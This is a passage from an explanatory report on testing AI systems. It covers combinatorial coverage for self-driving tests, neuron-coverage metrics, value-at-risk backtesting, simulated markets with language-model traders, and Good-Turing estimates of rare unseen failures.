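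Models that follow their assigned roles this closely are convenient to test with, but the mix of roles can then determine in advance whether a test produces a crash or a mild dip. In the earlier example, 12 funds that each sold $40 million after a 1% fall gave an r of 1.2. Adding six value investors who each buy $20 million after such a fall cuts net sales from $480 million to $360 million. This lowers r to 0.9 and the loop dies out, although the total fall is still 10%. With 12 value investors, r is 0.6 and the total fall is only 2.5%.

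Market rules matter as much. Lopez-Lira's simulated market can include borrowing, with margin calls (demands for more cash when prices fall) and forced sales for traders who can't pay. A model told to invest for the long term could otherwise wait for prices to recover, but these rules may force it to sell at the bottom. A pause in trading would help stop the fall, as it did in 2010, but only if the simulation lets buyers return during the pause.

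Language models add another complication because their training data includes accounts of past crashes. If a scenario closely resembles the crash of 6 May 2010, a model may recognise it and buy because prices recovered within minutes that day. The test would then be poor evidence of how the model would behave in a new crash, whose outcome is not in its training data. Changing the names, dates and price levels makes recognition less likely. A more reliable check is to run the same fall twice, once with a quick recovery and once with none, and see whether the model buys as readily in both.

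Since no single setting is right, it makes more sense to vary them. A central bank could run the same initial fall with several models, several wordings of the instructions and different shares of borrowed money, and measure r each time. It would be fairly reassuring if r stayed well below 1 in every version. If r rose above 1 only when more than half of the traders used the same model, the bank would know to watch that share in the real market. It would then need to find out which models trading firms use, which is much easier than discovering their strategies.

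## How coverage is measured and what it leaves uncounted

A central bank that varies the models, instructions and borrowing in a simulated market soon has more combinations than it can run, and testers of driving AI have the same problem. To judge whether they have run enough, testers often calculate coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that they have tested. The result depends heavily on how they define the set.

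### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose a tester varies five factors:

- road surface: dry, wet or flooded
- speed limit: 25, 40, 55 or 70 mph
- light: day, night or low sun
- traffic behind: none, distant or close
- road ahead: clear, stopped car, pedestrian or closed lane

These five factors have 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4 values, which gives 432 combinations. The tester can run fewer tests by making sure that every pair of values, such as "flooded" and "40 mph", appears in at least one test. There are 115 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them, one for each way to choose two of the five factors. The speed limit and the road ahead form 16 pairs, and a test can include only one of those, so the tester needs at least 16 tests.

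The 16 tests below cover all 115 pairs. Each cell is one test and gives the surface, the light and the traffic behind.

| Speed limit | Clear road | Stopped car | Pedestrian | Closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Dry, day, none | Wet, low sun, none | Flooded, day, distant | Wet, night, close |
| 40 mph | Wet, night, distant | Dry, low sun, close | Flooded, low sun, none | Flooded, day, close |
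| 55 mph | Flooded, low sun, close | Dry, day, distant | Dry, night, none | Wet, day, none |
| 70 mph | Dry, night, close | Flooded, night, none | Wet, day, close | Dry, low sun, distant |

Combinations of three values are harder to cover. There are 387 of them and each test contains ten, so 16 tests cover at most 160, or 41%. Covering all 387 would take at least 48 tests.

The gaps matter even for failures that need only two conditions. Waymo's flood recall concerned deep water on faster roads, and the table includes two tests on a flooded 40 mph road. But one also has a pedestrian ahead, and the other has a closed lane. A car that stopped for the pedestrian would pass without recognising the water. The tests leave out 227 triples, including the one that would expose the failure most clearly, a flooded 40 mph road with nothing else ahead.

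Pairwise testing scales well to larger problems. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. One program covered all pairs of values with 180 tests, while covering every combination of four values would take roughly 20,000.

### How many conditions a failure needs

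Testing every pair of conditions is enough only if failures seldom need three or more conditions to occur together. To study this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In a study of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults behind 109 recalls, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

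NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* defines the interaction rule as the pattern that nearly all failures involve one to six factors. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six values for systems that need strong assurance, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

In the medical study, 233 of the 342 recalls did not include enough information to count the conditions behind the failure. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the 97% figure is too high. The studies also include only failures that someone noticed, and a failure that needs eight rare conditions may never have happened. In tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, covering all pairs found over 80% of the faults in the planning itself but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces.

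Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a failure depends on the order of events. Driving failures often do. For example, a list of conditions would not fully describe the sequence of events that led the Waymo to drive on after losing sight of a police officer.

It is less clear whether the interaction rule applies to learned systems. In ordinary software, a fault may depend on an explicit rule, such as "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2", and a test that meets both conditions will trigger it. A neural network has no such rule, and each condition usually makes an error somewhat more or less likely.

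Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, tested how well results for one or two conditions predict results for more. They altered the inputs of five neural networks, including one that recognises traffic signs and one that detects objects in road scenes. They then trained a second model on the results of tests with up to two changes and used it to predict the results for the remaining combinations. For three changes with five levels of severity each, they ran 91 tests and predicted the other 125. They did not just multiply the accuracies for each change, because that assumes the effects are independent, and real effects often interact. Under that assumption, a network that is right on 90% of blurred images, 80% of enlarged ones and 70% of those with altered contrast should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of images with all three changes.

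The reported error in the overall estimates is less than 7%, but it reached 10.9 percentage points for one task in the region where all three changes were severe. This is good evidence that pairs largely determine a network's average accuracy under these changes. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures. A network that is right 99% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.99% of the time, even though their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point.

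Arif and colleagues note that their method may go wrong if three conditions together have an effect that pairs do not reveal, and that a modest number of three-way tests helps. Like a parameter grid, the method also relies on experts to list the conditions. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) make the fairly modest claim that ideas from combinatorial testing can add confidence in autonomous systems.

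Another difficulty is that many driving conditions are continuous. As *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) explains, the tester has to divide each one into a finite set of values. If "fog" means any visibility below 1,000 metres, one test at 900 metres covers it, even though a car may start to fail only at 100 metres.

Testers can also compare two sets of data by finding the combinations that occur in one but not the other. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses set differences to do this. For example, if a car meets 100 pairs of conditions in use and 12 of them never occur in its training data, developers know which 12 to collect or test next.

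### How much of a scenario database is covered

Many driving tests start from recorded traffic, so testers also need to know how well their scenarios represent the recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tried four measures of this on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones above German motorways. Their software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in.

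One measure uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "vehicle ahead in the left lane". With 18 tags and ten categories there are 180 combinations, and the tester chooses how many examples, n, each should have:

$$\text{coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{180}\sum_{\text{combinations}}\frac{\min(n,N)}{n}$$

Here N is the number of examples found for a combination, and n is the number required for full coverage. With n = 10, coverage is 100%. With n = 100, the total falls below 100% because the rarest combination has only 12 examples and so counts as 12% covered. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the recordings could reach 100% coverage without including any fog, rain or darkness.

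Another measure is the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining time, there was either no other vehicle or none that did anything matching the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding a single category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise coverage to 100%. Replacing all ten with "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would also do so, although a tester would learn almost nothing from those two. False detections can raise the figure too, because the measure counts every moment that the software assigns to a scenario, even wrongly.

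The remaining two measures count surrounding vehicles instead of time. Every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane was a main participant in some scenario. Coverage dropped when the researchers also counted vehicles farther to the side, because none of the ten categories includes a vehicle two lanes away as a main participant. Testers can use the lower figure to identify which category to add.

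Coverage of parameter ranges depends on the choice of categories in the same way. In the logical scenario from the start of this report, a truck cut in at a gap of 5 to 40 metres and up to 30 km/h slower than the car. If the tester divides these ranges into steps of 5 metres and 5 km/h, there are 42 cells, and 42 tests, one per cell, cover all of them. With steps of 1 metre and 1 km/h, there are 1,050 cells, and the same 42 tests cover 4% of them.

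*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving tests in simulators built on world models, combines several such figures into one score:

$$\text{Cov}=\alpha\sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d+(1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$$

Cov_d is the share of categories covered in one dimension, such as the operational design domain or the behaviour of other road users, and w_d is that dimension's weight. Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs covered. The method includes pairs because driving failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. A test that covers every single category but only 40% of the pairs scores 70% when α, the weight on single-category coverage, is 0.5 and 94% when it is 0.9, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell how many pairs are missing.

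Most coverage figures also give trivial and deadly situations equal weight. In the example of the million trips, testing only clear days and heavy rain covers two of the three situations and 99.998% of the trips, but it misses the wrong-way car, which accounts for about 97% of the expected cost.

### Coverage inside a neural network

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests run, and life-critical aircraft software must meet a strict standard for this coverage. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that this measure does not suit neural networks. A network performs nearly the same calculations on every image, so a single image can run almost all of its code.

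*DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed counting neurons, the small units whose outputs make up a network's calculations. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. For example, four neurons might output 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for one image and 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0 for another. Coverage would then be 75% with a threshold of 0.25 and 50% with a threshold of 0.5.

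Neuron coverage distinguishes between tests that run the same code. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% in three networks. This suggested that even a large test set leaves part of a network unused, and that testers should look for inputs that activate the rest.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a later version of neuron coverage that divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 2 in training and k is 4, test outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.9 cover two of its four sections. A related measure counts outputs outside the training range, which may indicate unusual inputs. Other versions count pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, according to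 *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020).

These measures are useful only if tests with higher coverage are better tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined this for neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added the goal of raising neuron coverage to programs that alter images to make a network fail. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, images that were less natural, and a narrower range of predicted classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already cast doubt on the link between such measures and a network's resistance to altered inputs.

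One likely reason is that a meaningless image can activate many neurons, while an image of a dangerous scenario, such as a person wearing reflective strips, may activate a fairly ordinary set. The findings are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but they do not show that unused neurons are harmless. Most of this research also concerns image classification rather than complete driving systems.

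Some later methods measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data, which *There is Limited Correlation* describes as surprise adequacy. DeepGini, a method that Arif and colleagues discuss, first tests the inputs about which the network is least certain. It scores each input as

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. A network that is split evenly between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" gets a score of 0.5, and one that is 99% sure gets about 0.02. This finds many errors quickly, but it puts confident errors last. Other testers have returned to conditions that people can name, such as blur and brightness, and to their combinations. These are easier to interpret, and a low figure tells the tester which condition to add.

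### Counting losses beyond value-at-risk

Banks and trading firms seldom count combinations, although they could. For example, if interest rates rise or fall, unemployment rises or stays low, and depositors stay or leave, there are eight possible combinations and 12 pairs of values. In the Federal Reserve's main recession scenario, rates fall and unemployment rises, and the Fed assumes in its models that depositors stay, so the test covers one combination and three pairs. Four scenarios could cover all 12 pairs, including rising rates and depositors leaving, which together brought down Silicon Valley Bank. A coverage figure would have made this gap visible, though the tester would still have to judge which combinations are plausible.

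Financial firms more often rely on counts of losses beyond value-at-risk, as in Kupiec's test. A model with a 1% value-at-risk should have about 2.5 such exceedances in 250 trading days, roughly a year. To decide whether a different number is just chance, the tester calculates

$$LR=2\ln\frac{(1-x/n)^{\,n-x}\,(x/n)^x}{(1-p)^{\,n-x}\,p^{\,x}}$$

Here x is the number of exceedances in n days, and p is the model's stated probability of an exceedance on any given day. The formula compares how well the observed rate and the stated rate fit the data. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester rejects the model if the result is above 3.84. With n = 250 and p = 1%, six exceedances give 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the test rejects a model for understating risk only when there are seven or more exceedances.

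International bank rules introduced in 1996 use simpler limits. A model with up to four exceedances in 250 days is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank may need more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone. The table shows how often a model with a stated exceedance rate of 1% would pass each standard.

| True daily chance of an exceedance | Expected in 250 days | Chance of four or fewer | Chance of six or fewer |
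|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 89% | 99% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 76% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 38% |

Even if exceedances are twice as common as the model predicts, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result. The calculation also assumes that exceedances are independent, whereas bad days in real markets cluster. A tester can check for clustering separately by looking for exceedances on consecutive days. If each day has an independent 1% chance of an exceedance, the chance of two in a row at any time in 250 days is about 2.5%, so even one such pair is a warning.

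As with once-in-a-century crashes, a record without extreme losses is weak evidence of how rare they are. A model might estimate that a certain loss occurs once in 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years. The chance of not seeing that loss in 250 days is 97.5% if the model is right and 78% if the loss is ten times as likely. For the same reason, 250 days of data cannot test a loss curve extended with extreme value theory. Counting the days when losses exceed value-at-risk also ignores how large those losses are, as does value-at-risk itself.

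### Estimating the chance of something new

All these measures start from a list of situations or a chosen threshold. A tester can also estimate how often a system will meet situations that are not on the list, using a method that Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into types, such as "mattress on the road". If 120 types appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to a new type is

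$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{120}{10{,}000}=1.2\%$$

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of events. To see why this works, remove one event at random and ask whether the other 9,999 include its type. They don't if the event was the only one of its type, which is true of 120 of the 10,000.

The same argument works with probabilities. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen once, divided by n, is

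$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term is the probability that type i does not appear in the first n − 1 events and then appears in the nth. The sum is therefore the probability that the nth event is of a new type, which is almost the same as the probability for the event after it. The tester does not need to know how many types exist.

This differs from the rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the probability of one particular type of event that has not happened. After 10,000 events, that limit is 0.03%. But there may be many types that have not happened, and their combined probability could be 40 times that limit, as in this example.

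The number of types seen twice helps to estimate how many types remain unseen. If f₁ types were seen once and f₂ were seen twice, there are probably at least about f₁²/(2f₂) unseen types, a lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao derived in 1984. When 120 types were seen once, the bound is 120 if 60 types were seen twice, and 7,200 if only one was. The chance of a new type is 1.2% in both cases, but a developer could realistically find and handle 120 new types, and probably not 7,200.

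The estimate assumes that events are independent and that the next one will occur under the same conditions as those recorded, so it can be badly wrong when a fleet enters a new city or meets its first major storm. It also depends on how people sort the events. If every animal on the road counts as one type, a first encounter with an elephant adds nothing to f₁, whereas a separate type for each dog breed raises f₁ even though the cars may treat all dogs alike. The estimate leaves out events that nobody notices or labels, and it does not distinguish harmless new events from fatal ones.

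### Why rare surprises can outlast repairs

Developers usually fix a failure and test again. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that this may barely reduce the number of failures if there are many dangerous situations and each is very rare. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles during a billion miles of testing.

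| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average appearances of each kind in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind seen | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

Suppose a car fails once every million miles, its failures are split evenly among many kinds, and each kind is repaired once it has been seen. If each kind turns up once every m miles on average, the share still unseen after n miles is about $e^{-n/m}$. With 100 kinds, a billion miles of testing leaves $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, unseen, so repairs remove almost every failure. With 100,000 kinds, the same testing leaves 99% unseen, and halving the failure rate would take about 69 billion miles, more than 250 times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June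 2026.

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two cases. In the billion miles, each car meets about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost every kind appears more than once, so the next surprise will probably be familiar. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear only once, so the next surprise has about a 99% chance of being new. A company could therefore use its own records to check which case is closer to reality.

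Koopman does not claim to have measured how surprises are distributed. His slide puts a question mark after "heavy tail", the large number of rare events that together carry much of the risk. Koopman (2018), in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV*, says that such a distribution *could* make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. His argument is about how much repairs help, not whether the risk can be measured. Even with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles is easily enough to estimate an overall rate of one surprise per million miles.

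One objection is that a fix often helps with more than one situation. If fixing each of the roughly 1,000 surprises also fixed 50 similar ones without overlap, about half of the 100,000 kinds would disappear and the distance between surprises would double. How well fixes carry over to similar situations therefore matters more than how many are made. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts that fixes always carry over, because many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is holding on to a fixed stop sign, the car should drive on once the pedestrian has let go and crossed. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it. Koopman also notes that retraining may not fix even the known problem, and cites Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses.

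Another reply is that a car can respond safely to something it does not recognise by slowing down or requesting help from a remote assistant. Koopman thinks driverless taxis need such assistants for general use. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough time to understand the situation. A power cut could also make many cars request help at once.

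Developers can also act on near misses before the same situation causes a serious crash. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers this a possible argument for safety, if the argument accounts for edge cases that occur together. If one storm floods 50 streets, a fleet may have 50 failures on the same evening, before engineers can learn from the first.

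### The "unknown unsafe" category

The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when nothing in a car is broken, such as a camera that can't see through fog. It groups scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The hardest group, often called "unknown unsafe", contains hazardous scenarios that developers don't know about. For the makers of the Honda and the Mazda, a pedestrian in reflective strips may have been in this group before Kidd and Spivey's tests. The tests made the scenario known, but it remains unsafe until the makers change the cars.

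Under the standard, developers reduce known hazards by improving the system or limiting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through methods such as long road tests, varied simulation and monitoring cars in use. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach assumes that the search finds hazards faster than software updates and changes on the road create new ones.

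Scenarios that nobody knows about can't be measured directly, but Good-Turing estimation can at least partly account for them. If the car mishandled six of the 120 events whose type appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next event is both new and mishandled is 6 in 10,000. If it handled all 120 correctly, then by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as roughly 3 in 10,000. This estimate may be useful for minor failures but is far too imprecise for deadly ones.

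A hazard that one company has recorded hundreds of times may be unknown to another. In his 2018 talk, Koopman recommended that companies share data on scenarios and obstacles so that each could test for dangers that only its competitors had encountered.
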